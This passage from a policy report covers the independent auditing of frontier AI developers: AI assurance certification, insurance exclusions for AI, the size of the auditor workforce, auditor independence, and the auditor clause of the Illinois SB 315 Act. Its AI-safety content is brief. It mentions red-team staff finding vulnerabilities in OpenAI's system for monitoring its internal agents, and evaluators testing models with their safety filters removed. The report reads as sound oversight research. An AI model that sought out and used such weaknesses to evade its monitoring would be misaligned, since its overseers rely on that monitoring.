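The AICPA's most ambitious step so far is a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering, announced on 19 October 2026, is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

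The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It includes technical tests of the agents and, as Desai notes, new tests every quarter. The design looks like a practical answer to the shortage of expertise, because accountants give an opinion on controls, which they know how to do, and a separate certificate covers how the agent behaves. It may also spare accountants from vouching for a model's behaviour, although that is an inference from the design.

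AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation to audit against it. Frequent updates suit a fast-changing technology, but they complicate an annual opinion because a report on a full year could span four versions of the criteria. Its readers would need to know which version applied when.

AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, roles that other professions often keep separate. Lenient certification would attract more customers, but AIUC would have to pay out when agents it had certified and insured caused losses. This gives it a reason to be strict, though a weak one if the amounts it insures are small.

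KPMG has so far been a customer of AIUC-1, obtaining a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff to record their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risks. KPMG is also joining a consortium that helps shape the standard. If it later audited other companies against AIUC-1, it would be applying a standard that it had helped write, from a company that had certified KPMG's own product.

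None of this would have settled whether D kept its promises. An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, so D could have had a certified customer-service agent and still released another model without the promised test.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

**Missing criteria** are the reason people in the profession give most openly. Jackson's comment about supplementing frameworks points to it, as does the joint paper with the Canadian accountants. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, described the problem to the Journal of Accountancy by asking, "What's the definition against which we're testing things?"

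The record of accounting firms in other fields supports this explanation. Sustainability was once unfamiliar to them too. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% got outside assurance on at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and more large companies turned to audit firms for this work in 2024. The Big Four also carry out audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Sustainability has published reporting standards, and the Act sets legal duties that apply to more than one company. Frontier AI frameworks have no such standards or shared legal duties.

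But missing criteria cannot fully explain the delay, because the standards don't stop an accountant from giving an opinion on D's test promise alone, once D has named the test. A simpler reason may be that hardly anyone has had to buy such an opinion. No American law yet in force requires one, and a developer that volunteers for an audit risks an unfavourable result. The Journal of Accountancy mentions demand as one factor that will shape this market.

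**Liability** is a plausible reason, but outsiders mostly infer it, and nobody quoted in *A new frontier* mentions it. The potential losses would still worry partners. If A made a $400,000 profit on its $2 million fee and had to pay for the full $1 billion of damage, one such failure in 2,500 audits would wipe out the profit on all of them. Courts would often limit who could sue, so the true exposure is probably much smaller. Large firms accept enormous potential claims when they audit banks, but they earn far more from those clients and have a century of experience judging the risk.

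**Lack of expertise** explains less than one might expect, because the standards allow firms to use specialists and the Big Four can afford to hire them, even though Homewood and colleagues rated those firms' knowledge of AI as low. Malackowski and Malackowski argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the real difficulty is fitting knowledge of frontier models into an assurance method that meets the rules on evidence and independence. They are outsiders to the large firms and co-founded an AI assurance company that could compete with those firms. Still, their argument fits the rules on experts, which leave the accountant responsible for judging work he or she may barely understand.

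**Conflicts with consulting income** have the least direct evidence behind them. Under the accountants' code of ethics, consulting for an audit client, business relationships with it and the relative size of its fees can all affect a firm's independence. A firm that advised D on its controls, or earned commission by selling D's models to other companies, might have to give up that income before it could sign an opinion on D. Many firms would rather keep the consulting work than take on a $2 million audit. This reason is inferred from the firms' incentives, and EY, KPMG and PwC did not give it when they described their services.

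If criteria are the main obstacle, the profession is moving more slowly than the law. In February and March 2026, the AICPA's auditing board proposed a broad revision of its attestation standards. The drafts include two new sections on sustainability but none on AI. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the revised standards would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, with earlier adoption allowed under some conditions. The Illinois audit duty starts almost 18 months before that date, so the first accountants to accept such an audit will probably work under the existing standards and use criteria that the developers wrote for themselves.

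## Professional indemnity insurance for those who audit AI

A firm that signs an opinion on a frontier developer needs a way to pay if the opinion turns out to be negligent. Professionals mostly rely on professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance in the United States, which covers damages and legal costs when someone claims their work was careless. Since late 2025, however, insurers have been moving to exclude AI from business policies, and the wording of some exclusions could apply even to an auditor that has never built a model.

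### How the cover works

Professional cover is usually "claims-made", which means that a claim falls under the policy in force when someone makes the claim. Home insurance, by contrast, usually pays for a fire that happened while the policy was in force. Under a standard American claims-made form analysed by PropertyCasualty360 (2018), the claimant must first make the claim during the policy period or an agreed extension. The alleged error must have happened after a "retroactive date" and before the policy ended, and the professional must report the claim as the policy requires.

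Suppose Auditor A signs its opinion on Developer D in 2028, an attacker uses D's model in 2030, and someone sues A in 2031. A's 2028 policy would not cover the claim. A needs a policy in 2031 with a retroactive date no later than the audit. If its insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2031 renewal, A loses cover for new claims about every AI audit it has signed. A research group that returned to research after two audits would also have to keep paying for cover, or buy an extension, for years afterwards.

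The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the retention is the first part of a loss, which the professional pays. Legal costs often count towards the limit, as they do in Tokio Marine HCC's *Accountants Professional Liability Insurance* (2023) and its policy for other professions, *Miscellaneous Professional Liability* (2017). A long defence then leaves less money for the claimant.

Professional indemnity policies commonly exclude bodily injury, property damage, war, and fraud or intentional wrongdoing. A separate general liability policy normally covers physical injury, but those sold to professionals often exclude mistakes in professional services. An auditor could therefore have no cover under either policy if a careless safety audit led to someone being hurt. This gap rarely matters to accountants, because accounting errors don't physically injure anyone. Engineers, whose mistakes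 do injure people, can buy professional cover that includes injury, and an AI auditor would need something similar.

An exclusion can also leave a professional to pay for their own lawyer. According to IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, 21 of the 22 exclusions in the standard American form free the insurer from defending the claim as well as from paying damages.

The war exclusion matters because a foreign state might be behind a serious attack that uses AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big “I”, an American association of insurance agents, quotes new wording that extends the exclusion to war by "cyber means". States often act through proxies, so it can be hard to tell whether such an exclusion applies. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an older war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017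 cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

### Auditors without cover

Business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers of AI, sponsored the research.

Auditors have their own reasons to refuse work. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors typically have far less capital than developers and may rationally decline to audit the highest-risk systems, where an independent assessment is most valuable. Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest but unfavourable report that hurts the developer's share price. An auditor without insurance would have to pay for its own defence even if it won.

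Some uninsured auditors might take the work anyway. Either a $20 million judgment or a $1 billion judgment would bankrupt an auditor with $1 million, so the threat of damages would give it little extra reason to guard against the larger disaster. The victims would also recover almost nothing. Insurance makes more money available to compensate them, but it weakens the auditor's incentive to be careful, although the retention and the prospect of a higher premium restore some of it.

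Insurers could in principle help vouch for auditors by asking who will do the work and refusing to cover unqualified teams, but cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study described by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced. An insurer that knew little about frontier AI would probably find it even harder to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

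### Insurers' moves to exclude AI

Most business policies written before generative AI became common do not mention it. Insurers call the resulting cover "silent AI". Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that policies are now starting to mention AI. Insurers dealt with cyber risk in much the same way, first excluding it from standard policies and then selling separate cover.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* adds that AIG told Illinois regulators it expected claims over generative AI to increase. AIG has since said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine and Fairfax among the insurers that have filed exclusions,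 and counts more than 60 insurance groups in all.

Most of these filings use three optional standard forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American market. The forms became available in January 2026 and apply to general liability insurance, so they do not change professional indemnity policies. However, Berkley wrote its exclusion for professional indemnity (E&O) policies, as well as for policies that protect directors and officers and for those that protect people who manage pension and benefit plans, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

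| Exclusion | Insurance it changes | Effect on a firm that audits AI but does not build it |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability: bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | Could remove cover for injuries linked to a client's model |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability: personal and advertising injury only | Could matter if a developer sued over a damaging report |
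| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed work: bodily injury and property damage | Probably little, as it mainly concerns manufacturers and contractors |
| Berkley's AI exclusion | E&O, directors and officers, and fiduciary liability | Could remove cover for the audit itself |

Verisk's main form, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces, excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, without specifying whose system. Many American courts read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer could argue that the form excludes an injury involving D's model even though A only audited D. A could reply that the injury arose from a careless audit, and that courts usually read exclusions narrowly. But A's general liability policy might well already exclude professional mistakes,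 in which case the new form would change little.

Berkley's wording is the greater threat. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI and, according to Insurance Journal, also those involving the development of AI or breaches of legal duties concerning its use. A claimant could hardly sue A over its audit of D without alleging that someone had used or developed AI, so a professional policy with this exclusion would probably not cover A for the audit.

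Even an exclusion limited to the policyholder's own use of AI could affect an auditor. If A had used a language model to search D's records and the model had missed the release that lacked a test report, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied because the error came from A's use of AI.

#### How far the exclusions have spread

Big “I” reports data from Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, for 1 January to 21 April 2026. Insurers filed 5,498 exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which add cover on top of other policies, and only 342 for professional liability policies. These figures include exclusions of every kind, such as those for the industrial chemicals known as PFAS, so the number of AI exclusions for professional liability policies must be below 342.

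Regulators have rarely objected. Insuraviews found that they had approved just over 41% of the filings on generative AI and rejected less than 1%. The same week, The Information, a technology publication, reported an approval rate above 80%. Pending filings might explain part of the difference. Even with approval, an insurer may keep an exclusion in reserve or apply it only to risky clients.

That makes it hard to say whether any AI auditors have lost cover, or how many. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that adoption would remain unclear until policies came up for renewal. She expected insurers to push AI exclusions hardest in E&O and directors' cover, but thought competition might lead some to charge more instead. Exclusions for AI agents may follow, since Verisk confirmed in July that it was considering them.

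John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and noted that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, but the warning seems sound for auditors, whose entire subject is AI. Some UK insurers have instead begun to state that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

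### New AI insurance, and who can buy it

A small market in AI insurance has grown up alongside the exclusions. The products that CSIS describes are mainly for companies that build or use AI:

- Munich Re's aiSure pays if an AI system performs worse than a target that the insurer and the customer agreed in advance.
- Armilla covers losses from poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer.
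- AIUC insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer.
- Testudo covers lawsuits against medium and large companies that use generative AI.
- AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

None of these policies is for firms that audit AI developers. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, which might help an auditor that already buys one of them. Counterpart has also expanded AI cover in its professional liability policies for small businesses because those businesses are using AI more, according to Insurance Innovation Reporter's *Counterpart Expands AI Coverage in Liability Products*.

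The closest match is probably errors and omissions (E&O) insurance for AI consultants. Embroker's *E&O Insurance for AI Consultants*, a guide from a company that sells insurance, describes claims by clients who lose money because of flawed or incomplete advice. That description would fit a claim by D against A, but it is less clear that it would fit one by an investor who relied on A's opinion or by someone injured in an attack.

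For now, an auditor would probably do best with an ordinary professional policy and a written addition to it. The addition should state that AI governance audits count as professional services, that no AI exclusion applies to them, and that the policy covers injuries caused by a negligent audit. It is uncertain whether an insurer would agree to all this at an affordable price.

Insurers struggle to price this cover because there is almost no claims history. An insurer that expects to pay out a full $10 million limit once in every 500 audits needs $20,000 per audit to cover its losses, or 1% of A's $2 million fee. If the true rate is one in 20, it needs $500,000, or a quarter of the fee. Nobody has enough data to choose between those two figures. An auditor accreditation scheme could make the estimate slightly more reliable, because the insurer would know that someone had checked the auditor's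 competence.

High coverage limits are also hard to obtain. OpenAI reportedly had no more than $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry lacked enough capacity for such companies. A small auditor is therefore unlikely to find $1 billion of cover.

Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. In May 2026 they argued that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. They may be right about ordinary business uses. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work best for the operational risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which a governance audit of D mostly concerns.

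For catastrophic losses, CSIS recommends a federal backstop modelled on American nuclear insurance, in which each operator has its own cover, the industry shares the next layer of losses, and the government backs both layers. One industry proposal for AI would start with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The nuclear scheme also protects suppliers and others who might be liable for an accident. If Congress copied that feature, a backstop could pay for much of the damage in the example without bankrupting A.

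### Existing rules that require cover

Certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its clause on liability and financing requires them to evaluate the risks of their certification work and show that they have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves, to cover their liabilities in each field and region where they operate. The clause sets no minimum amount and does not require insurance. An accreditor assessing a certifier of AI management systems ought to check whether the certifier's insurance policy excludes AI, since the certificate of insurance may not show the exclusion.

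The EU AI Act is stricter about insurance. Article 31 requires notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess certain products and systems, to take out appropriate liability insurance for that work unless the member state accepts the liability or carries out the assessment itself. An earlier EU directive on medical devices had a similar requirement, which applied to TÜV Rheinland when it approved PIP's quality system.

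The AI Act's requirement would not help Auditor A's victims, however, because notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models or audit the companies that train them. They assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for biometric identification. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

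The chartered accountants' institutes of England and Wales, Scotland and Ireland publish a minimum policy wording, ICAEW's *The Institutes’ minimum approved policy wording effective from 1 September 2021*. Its main clause covers "any civil liability" in connection with an accounting firm's professional business, which is wider than cover for negligence alone. A minimum wording also makes it harder for an insurer to add a broad exclusion. An evaluator outside the accounting profession does not have this protection and may have no duty to insure.

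### The example audit under a $10 million policy

Suppose A has a claims-made policy with a $10 million limit for all claims in a year and a $250,000 retention for each claim. Legal costs count towards both, and the policy excludes bodily injury, war and fraud. D had told A that it needed the opinion to close a $50 million funding round. An investor in that round sues A and wins $20 million, and A's defence costs $3 million.

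The total loss is $23 million. A pays the first $250,000 of the legal costs, and the insurer pays the remaining $2.75 million. That leaves $7.25 million of the limit for the investor, who is still owed $12.75 million after that is paid. A's share of the loss is therefore $13 million, or six and a half times its fee.

| What happens | Insurer pays | A owes |
|---|---|---|
| The investor wins | $10 million | $13 million |
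| The investor wins, but the policy has an exclusion like Berkley's | Nothing | $23 million |
| An injured person wins the same amount, with the same legal costs | Nothing | $23 million |
| The investor wins, but A's cover had lapsed before the claim | Nothing | $23 million |

In the first case, the investor's claim uses up the whole limit, leaving nothing for a hospital group that sues in the same year. A and its insurer would have good reason to settle early, perhaps even if they thought the audit was sound. Even if the policy covered injuries, its full limit would be only 1% of the $1 billion of damage.

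A could also lose its cover because of its wording. If the investor sued for deceit because A had claimed to have verified tests it never checked, the insurer could rely on the fraud exclusion. Many policies pay for the defence until a court finds fraud, but some then let the insurer reclaim the money.

If the attacker had worked for a foreign government, the insurer might also invoke the war exclusion. It would normally have to prove the connection, and intelligence agencies could hold much of the evidence. A might have to pay its own lawyers during the dispute.

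## How many people are qualified, and how they are trained

Even with good insurance, Auditor A would need staff who can run an audit and understand the safety of frontier models. Few people can do both. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one". The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in a client note, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), that the Illinois law's rules on competence and independence will probably limit the choice of auditors significantly at first.

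### Counting the pool

The evaluator METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she could raise enough money to make the group many times larger but could not find the people. METR's website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams, which roughly matches the figure of 35.

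Most of these people evaluate models rather than audit companies. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR had never claimed to have audited anything. METR has since moved closer to auditing. Its *Updates* include reviews, from October and November 2026, of two sections of an Anthropic risk report. Reviewing how a company reasons about its risks is good training for an adequacy assessment, but it doesn't teach anyone to check release approvals.

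Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the few specialised private evaluators. If all four were as large as METR, they would have 140 employees in total, including administrative staff. This is only a guess at the scale, and it excludes groups such as Transluce and AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits.

Many more people work in AI assurance generally than in auditing frontier AI developers. A UK government study in 2024 estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance and employed more than 12,500 people, though only 84 specialised in it. The study defined AI assurance broadly, so its total almost certainly includes many people who have never examined a frontier model. Frontier AI auditors could recruit people with audit skills from this group, but probably not many who could judge a biological-weapons test.

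Governments also employ evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Their institutes could lend specialists to auditors, but they also compete with auditors for staff. Brundage and colleagues point out that governments struggle to match private-sector salaries and keep experts.

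Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin that they were drafting a bill under which the government would do some auditing until there were enough private auditors. This would relieve the shortage only if the government could attract people whom private auditors could not.

Small organisations may also find it harder to protect a developer's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Other industries face this risk too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

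### How many people the audits would need

Demand for auditors depends on how many developers need an audit, how often they need one, how many people each audit takes, and how long those people spend on it.

Six developers is a reasonable starting point. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A particular law could cover fewer or more developers, and the drafters of the EU code assumed 5 to 15.

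The size of a team is harder to estimate because there have been so few audits. Recently, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and testing this single safeguard took six person-weeks. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

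If an audit takes six people 12 weeks, auditing six developers once a year would require 6 × 6 × 12 = 432 person-weeks, or nine full-time people each working 48 weeks a year.

Some proposals call for more frequent audits. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would have auditors examine developers twice a year, according to *The Auditor* on the blog thesythesis.ai. A Massachusetts bill would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, for a total of four examinations a year.

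| Scenario | Developers | People per examination | Examinations per developer each year | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit, as in Illinois | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Twice-yearly audit, as in the federal bill | 6 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Massachusetts bill | 6 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Massachusetts bill, more developers | 15 | 6 | 4 | 90 |
| Massachusetts bill, more developers and larger teams | 15 | 20 | 4 | 300 |

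The last row roughly follows Chiodo's demand that an audit team match the development team role for role. Twenty people may be too few for that.

These figures assume that auditors can spread their work evenly over the year. If all six annual audits fell in the same 12 weeks, they would need 36 people at once instead of nine. However, a compliance audit does not need six experts on frontier models. If two were enough, six simultaneous audits would need only 12 experts.

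The shortage therefore looks manageable for annual compliance audits but severe for anything like the Massachusetts bill, which would need about as many people as METR employs. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable.

Fees could probably cover the salaries. Six people on METR's top salary would cost about $755,000 for 12 weeks, well under half of A's $2 million fee, although A would also have to pay for insurance, security and computing. This fits Barnes's view that money is not the main constraint. A developer could still outbid A for the same people, partly by offering them shares.

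More auditors would not help much if developers gave them too little time. Leicht complains in *Send Them In* that developers gave outside evaluators only six days to investigate an incident. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to assess a model.

### How people learn the work

Brundage and colleagues think auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge for subjects such as biological weapons. Hardly anyone could have all of this, so they are describing a team. They expect people to learn partly through formal training and partly by working alongside other specialists.

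Universities are the largest untapped source of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving extra training to professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. A doctoral student in machine learning would still need to learn how to choose a sample, document evidence and resist pressure from a client to soften a conclusion. The student might also have a conflict of interest if they hope to work for that client after graduating.

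In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched a credential for experienced auditors called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold ISACA's main IT audit certificate or a comparable accounting or audit qualification. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques, which would not teach an auditor to judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

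ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes criteria for auditing AI systems and trains people to apply them. The criteria cover ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity, so they mostly suit ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring tools. Members of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors do similar work. Both organisations may help turn AI auditing into a profession, but membership or a certificate would not show that someone can assess catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for that purpose.

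### Mixed teams

Few people have both kinds of skill, so most proposals combine organisations. Homewood and colleagues suggest a Big Four accounting firm alone as the minimum for a compliance review. A more ambitious option adds an evaluation firm, and the most comprehensive one pairs the accounting firm with subject-matter experts.

They also considered consulting firms and law firms. They rated consulting firms highly on risk management but low on AI and compliance reviews, and saw no advantage over the Big Four. Law firms are good at internal investigations and interviews, which could help A find out who at D approved the untested release. Legal privilege can also protect sensitive findings from disclosure. That might encourage D's staff to speak openly, but privilege would be a poor fit for an audit meant to inform the public.

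D could organise a mixed team in three ways:

- hire the accounting firm and the evaluator separately
- hire a consortium
- hire one firm, which then subcontracts part of the work

Homewood and colleagues warn that separate contracts and consortia may confuse employees about who is responsible for what, and that any mixed team may blur accountability for the result. Subcontracting seems the best of the three because D, and anyone who later sues, can at least identify the firm in charge. It also fits Brundage and colleagues' proposal that a lead auditor take responsibility for the scope, conclusions and report.

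The lead auditor could still lead in name only, with a subcontractor doing all the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, because a similar requirement improved results in financial auditing. Having to sign should make A's partner more careful, but it would not make the partner better able to challenge a specialist.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

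A shortage of experts makes ordinary independence rules hard to apply. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, often because they used to work there. Former employees can find it hard to sell their shares quickly because many of these companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the client, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. Auditors may also own small stakes through index funds, and Brundage and colleagues want clearer rules for such cases.

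The exception for other team members is a compromise. If D's former safety researcher joined A's team while holding $3 million of D's shares, disclosure would warn readers about the conflict but not remove it, because the researcher would still lose money if the audit lowered D's value.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For instance, the former researcher could explain how D's test software works but not decide whether D had complied. That seems sensible, provided the researcher did not write that software.

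The usual limits on income from a single client, 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, are even harder to meet. An auditor that earned all its income in equal fees from the six companies in the White House agreement would get 16.7% from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to fall below 15%, and at least 11 to fall below 10%.

A earns $2 million from D, so it would need total fees of more than $13.3 million to keep D's share below 15%. Specialist auditors would have to find other kinds of work to earn that much. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI might need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also serve other AI companies. Raising the threshold would let specialists compete, but it would not make them less dependent on each client.

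Donations can avoid this problem. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it accepts significant free access to the companies' models. But METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, and advises the European AI Office under contract. If it became D's auditor, it might have to judge safeguards it had already reviewed, while advising the office that regulates D. In a larger field, different organisations could take these roles.

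### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have started to write their own rules for independence and access. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped launch according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), has published a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, helped develop the standard and describes how it puts each part into practice.

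SecureBio tests models in a form as close as possible to the one the public will use. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

SecureBio accepts payment from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never on terms that depend on the result. It discloses whether it received funding, along with other possible conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues write that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

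**Autonomy** means that the evaluator chooses its own methods and controls its own analysis. For example, D could not insist that an evaluator use only the ten quiz questions on which D's model had scored well.

**Transparency.** SecureBio's reports describe the tests, the settings, the results and how long it had access.

A developer can read the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

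These rules are most likely to cause disputes over redaction. Anthropic can require METR's six embedded staff to redact certain sensitive findings, although Amodei has said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An outsider who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether the finding was sensitive or just unfavourable.

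AEF-1 would improve A's work on D in some ways, by requiring A to disclose its fee arrangement and explain any limits on its access. But the parts that SecureBio and Brundage et al. describe cover evaluators' conduct and set no minimum qualifications. They also suit tests of a model better than a search through board minutes. Brundage et al. suggest that outside watchdogs check whether assessments meet the standard, which would give evaluators more reason to follow it.

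### Do all the examiners come from the industry?

thesythesis.ai argues that AI auditing has a structural problem that financial auditing does not, because "the competence to verify is the competence to produce". On this view, every qualified examiner either came from an AI company or could get a job at one. Licensing and training would not solve the problem, because anyone who became good enough to audit D would also become attractive to D.

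The first part of the argument is too broad, because some audit work doesn't require knowing how to build a frontier model. An auditor without that knowledge can notice that a release approval has no test report attached, and a biologist without it can judge whether a test would detect a model giving dangerous help with a pathogen. Attacking a safeguard is also different from building one, as the two people who spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system showed. But they needed considerable technical skill, and a developer might well want to hire them.

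Qualified people also come from outside the industry. METR has hired some of its researchers straight from undergraduate or doctoral study, and Brundage and colleagues' plan for academics would help more people enter the field this way.

Financial auditing also resembles AI auditing more than the argument suggests. An accountant who can audit a company's books can usually also prepare them, and many auditors later take jobs with clients. Other professions manage this conflict of interest with cooling-off periods and bans on owning a client's shares, while still using auditors who could find work elsewhere.

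The argument is stronger for future jobs. An accountant who annoys one client can still work for thousands of other companies, but a specialist in frontier models has only a handful of developers to work for. If A's best evaluator hopes to work at D in two years, a harsh report could hurt their chances even if A's fee is guaranteed. A two-year ban on joining an audited developer would reduce the temptation to soften the report. It would also make the job less attractive, so A would probably have to pay more to recruit from a small pool.

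## Illinois, 2026: the first binding rule on auditor competence

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and so the first to set minimum legal requirements for the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The Act sets out who may serve as auditor in three sentences, which the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, introduced eight days before the final vote.

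### How the wording developed

Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed audits twice. His 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, required only a "reputable third-party auditor". His later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, kept the word "reputable" and also required the auditor to use experts in both corporate compliance and technical safety. California legislators had dropped almost the same requirement from SB 53.

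SB 315, the bill that became law, had been idle for a year when Edly-Allen replaced its whole text on 11 May 2026. Her version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), included none of these requirements. It called for a third party to perform an independent audit "consistent with best practices", much as California's vetoed SB 1047 had. In committee two days later, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, objected that he saw nothing that "would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to the newspaper group CNHI.

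Edly-Allen filed new wording on 19 May, in the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Curran's Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI and Anthropic, which will have to hire an auditor, had all asked for changes. Curran voted for the amendment in committee the next day. Two further amendments did not change the auditor clause. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which also lists Curran among the eventual co-sponsors.

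| Version | Who may audit | Standard of work | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didech's bill, February 2025 | A "reputable" auditor | None | None |
| Didech's later bill | A "reputable" auditor that uses compliance and technical safety experts in the audit | None | None |
| SB 315, 11 May 2026 | A third party | "Best practices" | The audit must be "independent" |
| SB 315, 19 May 2026 and as enacted | A third party with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical safety experts | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | The audit must be "independent", with no financial interest either way and no pay tied to results |

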